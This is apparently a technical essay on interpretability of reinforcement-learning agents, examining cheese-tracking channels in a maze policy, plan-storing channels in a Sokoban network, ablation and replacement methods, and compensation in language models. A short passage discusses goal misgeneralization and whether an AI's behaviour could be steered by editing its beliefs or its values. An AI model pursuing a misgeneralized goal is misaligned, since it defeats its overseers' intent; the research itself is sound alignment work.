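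The decision-square experiment supports this reply. In that experiment, same-place swaps had about a quarter of the effect of other swaps (11% against 40%), compared with 70% of their effect in the whole-maze average. We would expect this difference if the walls cause small changes everywhere while the cheese's position matters at a few important squares. However, the two experiments used different mazes and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive.

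Averaging can't fully explain the weak effect. In a maze without loops, moving the destination changes the correct next move on every square along the route between the old and new destinations, and nowhere else. If that route has 40 squares, a mouse that always headed for the position encoded in the 11 channels would show an average change of 40/337, or 12%. The observed 1.26% corresponds to about four squares. Some of the shortfall is expected, because the mouse often ignores cheese and the other 117 channels still reflect the true position. In small mazes, the false position may also fall in the border, where the mouse cannot go.

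A commenter on the post suggested a measure that gives more weight to important squares. It uses a table, T, of the probabilities of moving from each square to each other square. Multiplying T by itself many times gives the probability of finding the mouse on each square after a long walk. Comparing these probabilities before and after a swap would show whether the swap changes where the mouse ends up. The calculation takes little computation because the mouse can reach only a few squares in one step, so most entries in T are zero.

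### What the swaps leave open

The two experiments together are good evidence that the 11 channels influence the mouse partly through the cheese's position, but they are not evidence that the list is complete. If all 11 channels depend only on the cheese's position, any five of them would also pass the same-place test, and so would a longer list of such channels.

The swaps also don't show that the network needs any particular channel. A channel that no later layer uses would pass the same-place test, because replacing it changes nothing. The other test wouldn't reveal that this channel has no influence, as long as some of the remaining ten channels affected the mouse.

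Researchers who look for circuits (parts of a network that together perform a task) in language models treat these as separate questions. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* discusses three criteria from earlier work. Roughly, a circuit should behave like the whole network on the task (faithfulness), leave out nothing relevant (completeness) and include nothing unnecessary (minimality). The maze experiments provide evidence mainly about faithfulness.

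A reversed swap would test whether the list of 11 channels is complete. The experimenter would leave those channels alone and replace the activations of the other 117 with activations from a second maze, identical except for the position of the cheese. If the list is complete, the mouse should still behave as if the cheese were in its original place. If the mouse heads for the new place, the other channels contain information about the cheese that the network uses.

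A channel can also pass the same-place test without encoding the cheese's exact position, because the hypothesis allows any function of that position. A channel that encoded only whether the cheese was in the left half of the picture would pass, as would one that encoded its distance from the corner. Redwood Research also points out that causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. For example, swaps between ordinary mazes can't distinguish a channel for cheese from a channel for yellow.

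False explanations can also pass when the effects of swaps cancel out on average. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) gives the example of a model that should report whether two binary inputs differ but always returns the first input, so it is wrong half the time. The false explanation that it returns the second input passed, because the swaps corrected as many answers as they spoiled. The same could happen in the maze network if someone measured only how often the mouse reached the cheese. Mini and colleagues avoided this by measuring changes in behaviour, which can't cancel out this way. Looking at each maze separately, as the *Pitfalls* post recommends, would still help show where the 0.88% comes from.

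Swaps that should change behaviour are harder to interpret than those that shouldn't. When a reader proposed adding them to causal scrubbing, one reply was that they might put the network into states it never normally enters, so even a correct explanation could fail the test. Swapping in a different cheese position does this, because the 11 channels then mark one place while other channels may still mark another, and no training maze had two pieces of cheese. Such swaps are closer to the approach in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical framework for testing simplified explanations of networks. In that line of work, researchers use the explanation to predict how the output should change, then check whether it does.

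There is also no agreed way to judge a partial success. Redwood Research tested three claims about a small network that checks whether brackets balance. Two pairs of claims preserved 88% and 84% of the network's performance, and all three together preserved 72%. More detailed explanations permit more swaps and so tend to score lower. One of the researchers later wrote that he no longer knew what such numbers meant, and that scores this low were at best a sign that the explanations were partly correct. Likewise, reducing the effect of a swap from 1.26% to 0.88% in the maze tests is clearly not a full success, but there is no established scale for how far short it falls.

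Mini and colleagues also use the swaps to argue that channel 55's negative values have little effect. Most of these values are computed from parts of the maze far from the cheese, so a same-place swap replaces them with values that reflect different walls. If the negative values mattered, behaviour should have changed more. This argument is reasonable, but behaviour did change by 0.88%, so the negative values may have some influence.

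### Belief or motivation

Even if channel 55 affects the mouse only through the cheese's position, the channel may not be part of the network's goal. The commenter who questioned the word "motivation" argued that moving the cheese would most obviously change the agent's belief about where the cheese is.

The team member who called "motivation" a shorthand replied that any motivation must ultimately consist of simple operations that are not themselves motivations. Anyone who examines one of these operations alone will always be tempted to say that it just records where the cheese is and that the real motivation must be elsewhere.

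The commenter accepted that motivation reduces to simpler parts, and that changing a belief can redirect behaviour. But the distinction between beliefs and values matters for control. If an agent is clever enough and makes complicated plans, there may be no reliable way to work out which false belief would make it, say, put the red balls in the blue basket. Editing its values might achieve this directly, if it has a separable part that contains them. The team member agreed that redirecting a highly capable AI through false beliefs was impractical, and said the project's main interest was in how training builds motivations.

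The swaps cannot settle the dispute over whether channel 55 is a belief or part of a goal, because both sides predict that a false position will send the mouse somewhere else. The false position would mislead the mouse about where the cheese is if the channel is a belief, and change where the mouse is trying to go if it is part of a goal.

The network's structure favours the commenter's reading of channel 55 on its own. In a large maze, a cell in the middle of channel 55 receives no information about the top-right corner, although the mouse's choice depends strongly on the cheese's distance from that corner. The choice must therefore depend on later layers or on information elsewhere in the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* tentatively suggests that some components push for the move towards the cheese, others push for the move towards the corner,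 and the mouse makes the move with the stronger total push.

To separate belief from motivation, researchers could, for example, train a network to seek the cheese when the maze has a blue border and avoid it when the border is red. A channel that was equally active at the cheese's position in both cases would encode its location, while one that was active there only when the mouse was seeking the cheese would encode a goal. The maze network's training never required it to separate the two, because reaching the cheese was always rewarded. It would also help to run the swaps at successive layers. Once a layer's channels mix the cheese's position with the route to it, swaps from mazes with different walls should start to disrupt the mouse's navigation even when the cheese is in the same place.

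Peli Grietzer, who found channel 55, gave the team's most specific argument for "motivation". He thought that channels such as 42 and 88 each start a computation that encourages the mouse to pursue the cheese under slightly different conditions. A simple record of the cheese's position would not need several channels with different effects. If he is right, the 11 channels are not interchangeable, and they help determine when the mouse pursues the cheese as well as where it goes.

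## Telling copies from channels with different jobs

If Grietzer is right, the 11 channels look alike but have different jobs. Channels are copies only if later layers use them in the same way, which an activation map can't show. The swaps between mazes mostly replaced all 11 channels together, so they provide little evidence about differences among them. Researchers can look for differences in the maps, in the weights that later layers apply to each channel, and in the effects of editing one channel at a time.

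### Comparing the maps

Two channels can mark the cheese equally well and still have very different maps. Suppose another channel has the same usual values as channel 55 (0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 elsewhere), and both vary independently around those values with a standard deviation of 0.1. The correlation between the two maps is then 0.2, because 255 of the 256 cells contain only background. A ReLU sets almost all of that background to zero, which raises the correlation to about 0.93. Both figures are relevant because later layers in the maze network receive the channels both with and without a ReLU.

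A high correlation can also hide a difference that appears in only a few mazes. A more informative test is to record each channel's value at the cheese in several hundred mazes and check whether the gap between two channels depends on anything. Suppose channel A is always 0.6 at the cheese, while channel B is 0.6 when the cheese is near the top-right corner and 0.2 when it is far away. Both maps peak at the cheese every time, but a later unit that responds only to values above 0.4 would respond to B only when the cheese was near the corner. Noisy copies, like those in image classifiers, would also have gaps, but without such a pattern.

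### Comparing the weights that read each channel

Even identical maps don't prove that two channels are copies. If A and B are equal on every input, a filter k in the next layer receives

w_k,A ∗ A + w_k,B ∗ B = (w_k,A + w_k,B) ∗ A

where ∗ stands for convolution. On ordinary inputs, only the sum of the two sets of weights matters. One filter might read only A and another only B, and nobody could discover this by watching the mouse. It would become important as soon as someone edited A alone, because only the first filter would react.

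The weights can be compared directly. A convolution with 128 filters, each three cells by three, applies 128 × 9 = 1,152 weights to each input channel. Cosine similarity compares the lists of weights for two channels. It is 1 if the lists are proportional with the same sign and averages zero if they are unrelated. For random lists of this length, it typically differs from zero by about 0.03. A similarity of 0.3 would be strong evidence of partly shared use by that standard, but trained weights aren't random, so a better baseline is the similarity among all 8,128 pairs of channels in the layer. The 11 tracking channels make up 55 of those pairs.

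The maps must be lined up first. If B marks the cheese one cell to the left of A, a filter that treats the two alike has to read B one cell further left, so its weights on A and B could have a similarity of zero. The comparison also needs repeating for the third Impala block, which may treat the channels differently than the next residual block does.

Different weights may still have the same effect on the mouse, because later layers combine the filters again. Integrated gradients is a method that takes those layers into account. It estimates how much each activation x_i contributes to an output F, compared with a baseline x′ such as the activations without cheese:

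IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The integral averages the sensitivity of the output F to x_i along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual activations x. The contributions of all the activations add up to F(x) − F(x′). If F is the network's preference for moving towards the cheese, copies with equal activations should make similar contributions in every maze.

### Making the same edit to each channel

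Swapping the maps of two channels can't show whether the channels are copies if the maps are identical, because the swap changes nothing, however the later layers use them. The experimenter therefore has to make the channels differ. One way is to add a false cheese signal to channel A alone, record the mouse's action probabilities on every square, and then repeat both steps with the signal at the same place in channel B alone. If A and B are copies, the two edits should have the same effect in every maze.

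The edits also need the same effective strength, or a weak copy will look like a specialised channel. Suppose the probability that the mouse turns towards the false cheese is 1/(1 + e^−(b + s)), where b is its existing inclination to go that way and s is the push from the edit. Take one place near the mouse's usual route, with b = −1, and another far from it, with b = −4:

| Place | No edit | Weak push (s = 1.5) | Strong push (s = 4) |
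|---|---|---|---|
| Near the usual route | 27% | 62% | 95% |
| Far from the usual route | 2% | 8% | 50% |

A weaker edit can seem to work in only one part of the maze even when both channels do the same job. To rule this out, one can reduce the stronger edit until both edits have the same average effect, then compare where in the maze each one works.

### Differences among the 11 channels

Mini and colleagues edited channels 55, 88 and 42 separately. Editing channel 88 had a very similar effect to editing channel 55. Editing channel 42 had a very different effect, which they describe as confined to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. They also report that integrated gradients, which Ulisse Mini calculated, indicate that later layers use channels 55 and 42 very differently.

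The comparison of edits is weaker evidence for a separate job than it first appears, because the team judged the effects by eye and channel 42 behaves much like the weak copy in the table. Edits to channel 55 also work best in the upper right, where the mouse tends to go anyway. The integrated gradients are better evidence, since a weak copy should make smaller contributions in the same pattern, but the team published no figures for them. They also say they don't know how to steer the mouse reliably with channel 42 and don't understand in any depth how the rest of the network uses any of the 11 channels.

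Another hint comes from an experiment in which Mini and colleagues edited only seven "effective" channels: 8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113. They left out 7, 42, 44 and 99. This grouping agrees with the earlier edits, because 55 and 88 are in the set and 42 is not. However, they don't explain how they chose the seven. Channels 7, 44 and 99 could have special jobs, or could have little influence at the strengths the team tried.

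Grietzer called each channel a "perceptual gate" to its own cheese-seeking computation. The condition that opens the gate could act in either of two places. The channel's activation at the cheese might depend on the surroundings, and comparing maps would reveal this. Or the channel might mark the cheese equally strongly everywhere, while its effect depends on what later layers receive from other channels.

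If the second possibility is right, something must make an edit to channel 42 work only in certain places. A convolution applies the same weights at every position, so it can't treat the top-right corner differently because of its position alone. Its output could still differ there because of the walls or the edge of the picture. The layers after the last Impala block have separate weights for each position, so they could also cause the difference.

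Turner cites the different effects of channels 55 and 42 in support of shard theory, which holds that training gives an agent several goals that become active in different situations. Each goal consists of smaller pieces ("subshards") that researchers can influence separately. Channels with different jobs would fit this theory well, but the published evidence distinguishes at most two kinds of channel, and 55 and 88 currently look like copies. Nobody has published a comparison of all 55 pairs of channels, and even the seven effective channels might differ in mazes that the team didn't examine.

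The later layers tolerate disagreement among the channels. Editing channel 55 alone leaves the other ten encoding the real cheese's position. Mini and colleagues point out that this conflict could have ruined the mouse's navigation, for example if the network had used the cheese's position to work out where the top-right corner was. The mouse usually still finds its way through the maze. This would happen if the channels were copies whose signals add up, but also if they were separate computations that each pull the mouse somewhere.

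### Two boxes, one square

The Sokoban network has a much clearer case of channels that look like copies but have different jobs. The box-movement channels for one direction differ in how far ahead they predict. Taufeeque and colleagues found that short-term channels mainly predict moves up to about 10 steps away, and long-term channels predict moves about 10 to 50 steps away.

Suppose one box will cross a square going right, and another box will later cross the same square going down. A short-term channel marks the move right. A long-term channel marks the move down, which appears in a short-term channel only after the first box has passed.

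The network needs somewhere else to keep the second move because the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. At each square, the direction with the strongest activation weakens the others, which helps the network settle on one route when several are available. When the team set the weights between the down and right channels to zero in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. If the moves of both boxes were in short-term channels, one would tend to erase the other. The long-term channels aren't part of this suppression, so the second move can be kept there.

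Taufeeque and colleagues traced how the waiting move gets through. An activation h in this network is approximately

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

where μ is a constant, o and i carry incoming signals and can be positive or negative, and j is a gate between 0 and 1. (The formula replaces the network's memory term with its average, which lowers performance by about 21%.) While the move to the right is pending, the short-term channel for right pushes j towards zero in the short-term channel for down. The long-term channel is already sending its signal, but the closed gate keeps the short-term channel inactive. Once the first box has moved, the suppression stops, j rises and the short-term channel for down becomes active.

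Long-term and short-term channels can look like copies if someone examines their maps at the wrong moment. In most directions, the long-term activation fades after the transfer to the short-term channel. In the upward direction it doesn't, so both channels can mark the same move at once. Telling them apart then requires maps from earlier in the episode.

Taufeeque and colleagues give two reasons for the large number of channels: the channels look ahead by different amounts, and having more of them speeds up planning. Each convolution can carry information only one square in each direction, so having channels for the same move in several layers lets a plan grow by several squares before the player acts. On a 20×20 board, plans extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four steps. The team didn't test how much more slowly plans would grow with fewer channels.

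Sorting the hand-labelled box-movement channels by layer and time range accounts for most of the apparent duplication:

| Direction | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 short, 1 long | none | 1 short |
| Down | 1 short, 2 long | 2 short, 1 long | none |
| Left | 1 short, 1 long | 2 short | 1 short |
| Right | 2 short | 1 short, 1 long | 1 short, 1 long |

The 20 channels fall into 16 combinations of direction, layer and time range, so only four pairs share all three labels, and even these may not be copies. For example, the two long-term channels for down in the first layer have opposite signs. The team noted that one of them sometimes also marks the player's moves to the right. In the other, the activation in the upper-right corner changes over the episode.

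An edit also affects long-term and short-term channels differently. When a planned path runs into a wall, a negative activation appears there and spreads back along the path, removing the path from the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues searched 512 levels for cases where a planned square had lost more than half its activation next to a negative activation. When they made the negative activation positive, the planned square kept its activation in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. Their explanation is that squares in short-term channels also lose activation to competing directions, which this edit doesn't prevent.

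The four other Sokoban networks that the team trained also have separate long-term and short-term channels. The team's labelling program found two to five long-term channels and 26 to 31 short-term channels in each. In the original network, it found five long-term channels, compared with eight labelled by hand, so the exact split is uncertain.

### One set of channels for several goals

For the maze and Sokoban networks, the question is whether several channels do the same job. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes a network that uses one set of channels for several goals. This network, a five-layer Heist agent, trained for about 800 million steps on an unlimited supply of levels. The same small design never learned to play well when trained on a fixed set of levels.

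In the T-shaped maze described earlier, the average activations for the four objects rose and fell together, with correlations above 0.93. These correlations are between recordings of the same channel with different objects, so they don't show that different channels are copies of each other.

High correlations alone don't show that a channel encodes the target either. The walls and the agent's route were the same in all four recordings, so a channel unaffected by the object would have a correlation of 1. The constant gap between the recordings is better evidence. A channel might have a higher average for the green key than for the blue one throughout the walk, and later layers could use this difference to identify the target.

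The author tested this by adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The agent was in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different object in each arm. It normally went for the blue key, which it had always needed first in training.

| Layer | Amount added | Object collected | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| Fourth probed convolution | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
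| Fourth probed convolution | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| Second probed convolution | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |

The agent could still navigate the maze, though at the largest shifts it more often collected nothing. The gem was the hardest object to select. Shifts in the first layer reached 50%, compared with 12% in the second probed layer and 3% in the fourth.

The author explains the switch to green using the negative regions described earlier. These regions fade as the agent collects objects, so adding a positive number makes the activations resemble a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. But this doesn't explain why a negative shift in the fourth probed layer leads the agent to the red key, which comes after green. The author suggests a kind of wraparound but is unsure. It is also hard to predict which shift will select which object. The experiment therefore shows that the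 overall level of activation can change the target, but not that the network normally chooses its target this way.

### Thirteen channels and a second network

A more natural edit supports the explanation based on negative regions. The author set the activations to zero in three arms of the cross-shaped maze, and the agent always went into the fourth. Zero is within the normal range because activations are close to zero in regions the agent has finished with. When the author moved the objects between arms, the agent still avoided the edited arms, so it was responding to the place rather than a particular object.

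The author then removed channels from the edit one at a time and found that 13 of the 32 were enough to keep the agent out of any chosen region. Leaving out one of these 13 lowered the success rate by up to 25%. The 13 are therefore not spare copies of one another, at least for this purpose, and some matter more than others. The other 19 may do something else, do nothing, or be able to replace some of the 13. Removing channels in a different order might have left a different set.

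The edit sets a region to zero, which removes everything the chosen channels encode there, including any information about walls. The agent might then avoid an arm because it no longer receives a signal to visit it, as the author concludes, or because the arm no longer looks like a corridor.

The four objects may have shared channels only because the network had too few to represent their unrelated signals separately. To check, the author trained sparse autoencoders on two of the layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active at a time, and then reconstructs the activations from those features. If separate signals for the keys and the gem were mixed in the same channels, the autoencoder might assign each signal to its own feature.

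The author trained five of these autoencoders for each layer, each with four times as many features as the layer had channels. When the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, the agent performed at 99.6% of its original level for one layer and 102% for the other. But the features didn't separate the objects. The author set one feature to a chosen value at one place in a maze with all four objects, and recorded which object the agent pursued. Like the original channels, the same feature could send the agent to different objects depending on its value.

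This result is expected if the network encodes the target by signal strength, because one feature of varying strength is then a simpler description than four separate features. But the result isn't decisive, because the autoencoders processed one cell at a time and so couldn't detect features that depend on a pattern across several cells. With so many features, they could also have reconstructed the activations almost perfectly by passing each channel through nearly unchanged. Most of the edits that redirected the agent also used values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations, which later layers almost never receive.

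*Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks’ Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to another game-playing network, a deep Q network, which estimates the future reward of each possible action. DuPlessie found a number of interpretable features, but also many that never activated, and concludes that the method needs more adaptation to reinforcement learning. When a sparse autoencoder fails to separate a network's goals, the cause may therefore be the autoencoder as well as the network.

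The Heist results come from one game, one small network architecture and mostly one checkpoint. The negative regions also appeared in other checkpoints, but the roles of individual channels drifted during training, so the 13 channels may not be the same ones across them.

The author suggests that networks with one goal may develop dedicated channels, while networks with several goals use the same channels for different goals. The comparison with the maze network can't establish this, because the two networks also differ in depth, width and training levels. The maze network also never had a second kind of goal, so channel 55 might respond only to cheese, or it might mark whatever object the mouse is supposed to reach. The two would look the same in mazes where cheese is the only such object.

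## Removing the variable when several channels carry it

Deleting one channel is a poor test of its importance when other channels carry the same variable, because the others may be enough to keep the network's behaviour unchanged. Even a channel without copies can look unimportant if later layers compensate for its loss.

### Four copies and a threshold

Suppose four channels are copies, and each adds 1 to the score for turning towards the goal. The mouse makes the turn if the score is at least 1.5.

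| Copies removed | Score | Does the mouse turn? | Ways to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Yes | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | Yes | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | No | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | No | 1 |

Removing any one of the four channels that carry the variable doesn't change the action, so ablating channels one at a time gives all four the same rating as a fifth channel that no later layer uses. Removing any two doesn't change the action either. It changes only when three are removed.

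The easiest remedy is to record the score as well as the action, since the score falls by 1 each time a copy is removed. In the maze network, the score could be the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two moves. But the score doesn't reveal backup copies when a later unit passes on only the largest of the four values, because that unit's output stays the same until the last copy is removed.

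Group ablation removes several channels together. One test shows whether the group matters but not which members are responsible, and the experimenter has to know which channels to group. A layer with 128 channels has 8,128 pairs and 341,376 sets of three, so trying them all quickly becomes impractical. Limiting the search to the 11 tracking channels reduces it to 2,048 subsets, including the empty one.

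Deleting random subsets of channels is a good compromise. Suppose an experimenter gives each channel a 50% chance of deletion in every trial. The mouse then turns in 7/8 of the trials in which a particular copy survives and in 1/2 of those in which it doesn't. The difference is 3/8 for each copy and zero for the unused fifth channel. About 100 trials are enough to tell the copies from the unused channel, and every trial tests all the channels at once. However, deleting half of a whole layer could easily break the network. With a 10% chance of deletion, the difference for each copy shrinks to 0.027, and the experimenter needs a few thousand trials.

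Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among the channels. Let v(S) be 1 if the mouse turns when only the channels in set S are present, and 0 otherwise. With n channels, the value of channel i is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

where S runs over all sets that don't contain i. This is the average effect of restoring channel i when the experimenter restores the channels in random order. In the example, the turn returns with the second copy restored. Each copy comes second in a quarter of all orders, so each gets 1/4, and the unused channel gets zero.

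Calculating Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of channels, which is feasible for 11 channels but not for 128. Averaging over 200 random orders of 128 channels takes about 25,600 ablations, each repeated over many mazes. Shapley values also don't distinguish copies from channels that are all necessary. Four channels would each get 1/4 whether any one of them could produce the turn alone or all four were required.

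Searching for missing members of a group takes less computation if the experimenter removes the known members first. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each remaining component's effect with and without the known group, and rank the components by how much the effect grows when the group is removed. In the four-copy example, removing two copies makes each of the other two decisive. To search directly for cheese channels that visual inspection missed in the maze network, an experimenter could delete the 11 tracking channels and then test the other 117, which takes 236 evaluations per maze.

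### What to put in a deleted channel's place

The three usual replacements for a channel's activations are zeros, the channel's average activations, and its activations on another input (resampling). They can give different results even when no other channel carries the same variable.

Channel 55 is about 0.6 at the cheese and −0.2 in the other 255 cells. The skip connection carries negative values past the next residual block, so on that path, setting the whole channel to zero removes only three quarters of the difference between cheese and no cheese in the cheese's cell. It also moves every other cell a quarter of the way towards the value that marks cheese. Inside the block, a ReLU already sets negative values to zero, so zeroing the channel removes the cheese's mark completely and changes nothing else.

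Mean replacement avoids most of this problem. If the cheese is equally likely to be in any cell, the average of channel 55 is about −0.197 everywhere, which is almost the same as a map without cheese. But the average depends on the mazes. In full-size training mazes, the nine cells nearest the top-right corner would each average about −0.11, leaving a faint mark there. An average can also be a value that the channel never takes, as when a channel that is always +1 or −1 averages zero.

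Resampling uses realistic values, but it adds false information as well as removing true information. Suppose the score in the four-copy example measures how far the correct turn leads another turn, and each resampled copy supports that other turn. The lead falls from 4 to 2 after one replacement and to 0 after two, so the mouse changes its action after two replacements instead of the three needed with zeros.

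Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. If a component has activation a on one input and a′ on a contrasting input, replacing a with v is a dose of

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

The dose is +1 when the edit leaves the component's value unchanged, 0 when it sets the value halfway between those on the original and contrasting inputs, and −1 when it sets the value to the one on the contrasting input. For channel 55 at the cheese's cell, zeroing is a dose of −0.5 if the contrasting input is a maze without cheese in that cell. Zeroing another channel could be a very different dose, so comparing channels by zeroing each one confuses how much the network uses a channel with how far the edit moved its value.

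Zero can also lie outside a channel's normal range. Channel 7 in the maze network's last convolutional layer never comes near zero, so zeroing it gives later layers an input they never receive in ordinary mazes. Channel 121 in the same layer is often close to zero, so zero is a much more reasonable replacement there. A histogram of a channel's activations is enough to check whether zero is in its normal range.

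Resampling needs several replacement inputs because the result depends on which one is used. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used 15 alternative inputs for each ablation in a language model and found large differences between their results.

### Removing channels from the maze network

After finding channel 55, Grietzer set it to zero in dozens of mazes. Mini and colleagues report that this weakened the mouse's pursuit of the cheese "reliably but subtly" and didn't otherwise change its behaviour. They give no figures for the effect.

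Zeroing channel 55 may have only a small effect because the other ten tracking channels still guide the mouse to the cheese. But the effect would also be small if the later layers made little use of channel 55, or if the faint marks in the other 255 cells partly offset the deletion. Subtracting the effect of cheese from all 128 channels weakens cheese-seeking far more, so the layer as a whole clearly matters. Zeroing channel 55 alone can't show how much each channel contributes.

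Zeroing a channel can even help the mouse reach the cheese more often. The researcher who identified channel 121 as a signal to go up zeroed it in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse starts in the bottom left, so it rarely needs to go up. The mazes were 15×15 because the unmodified mouse almost never reached the cheese in full-size ones.

Zeroing channel 121 raised the share of mazes in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. Only the modified network succeeded in 15.7% of the mazes (about 157), and only the original did in 3.5% (about 35). This difference is far too large to be due to chance.

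The signal to go up therefore affects the mouse's moves, and in these mazes it often sends the mouse the wrong way. Ranking channels only by how much deleting them lowered success would have put channel 121 last. Measuring how often the mouse goes up would avoid this, as would including mazes in which going up is correct.

Other channels in the same layer as channel 121 also seem to signal "up". The same researcher labelled channel 71 "up" too, and thought channels 35 and 7 signalled "up" along with another direction. These labels are tentative because they mostly come from one pair of mazes and its rotations. If they are right, the other channels don't fully replace channel 121, because deleting it alone changes where the mouse ends up.

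The researcher also zeroed 16 channels in this layer that seemed important for the pair of mazes that differ in one wall. This changed the action probabilities a great deal, but the mouse would still have gone to the cheese in the maze tested. The researcher concluded that many channels share the information.

That conclusion is plausible, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The channels were chosen by how they reacted to a change in route, and they probably help the mouse reach the corner as well as the cheese. Deleting them could weaken both tendencies and leave the balance between them unchanged. The researcher also warns that zero makes little sense as a value for some important channels, such as channel 7.

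### Removing the Sokoban network's stored plans

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a larger ablation on the Sokoban network, comparing the 59 path channels (the box-movement, agent-movement and combined-path groups) with the other 37. At each step, they set the chosen channels' values from the previous step to zero, then let the network compute new ones. This removes what the channels had stored but still lets them take part in the current step's calculations.

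| Channels ablated | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% ± 2.8% |
| A random 37 of the path channels | 41.3% ± 2.4% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% ± 1.9% |

The drops are relative to the original solve rate on medium-difficulty levels. For example, if the intact network solved 80% of the levels, a 57.6% drop would leave it solving 34%.

The random 37 channels make up 63% of the path channels and account for 72% of the loss. If the path channels were interchangeable copies with capacity to spare, removing the first few would do little harm and most of the loss would come from removing the last ones, as in the four-copy example.

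The results are much closer to what we would expect if the channels contributed independently. Suppose ablating any one path channel makes the network fail a given level with probability q, regardless of which other channels are missing. To get a loss of 57.6% from 59 channels, we need (1 − q)^59 = 0.424, so q is about 1.4%. The predicted loss for 37 channels is then 1 − (1 − q)^37 = 41.6%, and the observed loss is 41.3%. The fit is only suggestive, because we can check it against only one number and the channels are unlikely to be equally important.

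Some of the path channels could still be copies of one another. The 59 channels cover four directions, two kinds of moving object and different time ranges, so a random selection mixes channels with different roles. The selection would include all three box-movement channels for "up" 24% of the time. A better test for copies would remove one, two and then all three of the channels for the same direction and time range.

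The other 37 channels include the eight that mark the player's next move. Editing those eight changes the move almost every time, even though ablating the 37 causes only a small loss. The network can recompute the next move at each step, so losing the previous value does little harm. The ablation measures how much the network relies on a channel's memory, which is only part of the channel's importance.

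When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state with its average at the start of each step, the network solved no levels. The losses from removing the path channels and the other channels separately add up to only 68%. This gap may come from the different replacement method, from removing all the channels together, or from both.

### When later layers make up for the loss

A deletion can also have a small effect because later components respond to it. Suppose channel 55 adds 1 to the score for moving towards the cheese, and a later unit that reads channel 55 subtracts 0.7. Zeroing the channel removes both contributions, so the score falls by only 0.3. Such a small drop looks like redundancy, although no other channel carries the cheese's location.

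Most evidence for such compensation comes from language models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) describes a group of components in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Attention heads copy information between words, and some of them normally supply the name. When the researchers disabled these heads, other heads took over.

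Gong and colleagues measured how much backup heads hide the effect of removing the main ones. Removing the three main heads lowered the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight backup heads lowered the lead 1.9 times as much as the separate effects would suggest. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component when each component is examined only in the intact network.

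McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters. After they replaced one attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more to the most likely next word. Other late layers, which normally lowered that word's score, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of what was lost. The model was trained without dropout, so compensation doesn't require it.

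Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the amount of compensation varied widely from one piece of text to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They estimate that, on average across many layers, a normalisation step that rescales the activations makes up for roughly 30% of a deleted head's direct effect. Deleting a head usually makes the activations smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies what is left. Zeroing disturbed this step more than mean replacement or resampling did. The maze network's residual blocks contain no normalisation, so this mechanism doesn't apply there.

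Ahmad and colleagues argue that most apparent backups don't switch on at all. In their view, a later component already opposes the deleted one in the intact network, as in the example with channel 55, and the deletion merely removes the reason for its opposition. They tested this in four language models by weakening one or two important neurons in steps. A backup that switches on should do nothing until the loss reaches some threshold. A standing counterweight should change in proportion to the loss:

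E(λ) = b + γλ

Here E is the later component's contribution to the answer, λ is the dose and b is a constant. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well.

This is good evidence against sudden switching in that task, which was judging statements true or false, but it doesn't rule out backups elsewhere. In the GPT-2 small example, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight line, and the other three remain unexplained.

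The same test would work in the maze network. An experimenter could lower channel 55's mark at the cheese in small steps and record how each later channel's contribution to the move changes. A straight line with a negative slope would indicate a counterweight. If no later channel responds but deleting channel 55 still has little effect, it becomes more likely that other channels carry copies of the mark or that the network doesn't use channel 55.

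### Erasing directions instead of channels

Deleting whole channels removes everything they carry, including information about walls. Concept erasure is meant to remove only the target variable, wherever it appears in the layer. It treats the layer's activations as one long list of numbers and removes particular weighted sums of them, called directions.

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the variable, removes the direction the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what remains. It repeats this until linear classifiers can no longer predict the variable. In word representations, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at identifying gender associations from 100% to 49.3%.

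INLP may need several rounds even when only one channel responds to the variable. In the earlier example, the probe reads a noisy cheese channel A and a wall channel B. After INLP removes the probe's direction, the remaining direction still has a correlation of 0.30 with the cheese's position. A second round removes that direction too, so nothing is left of either channel.

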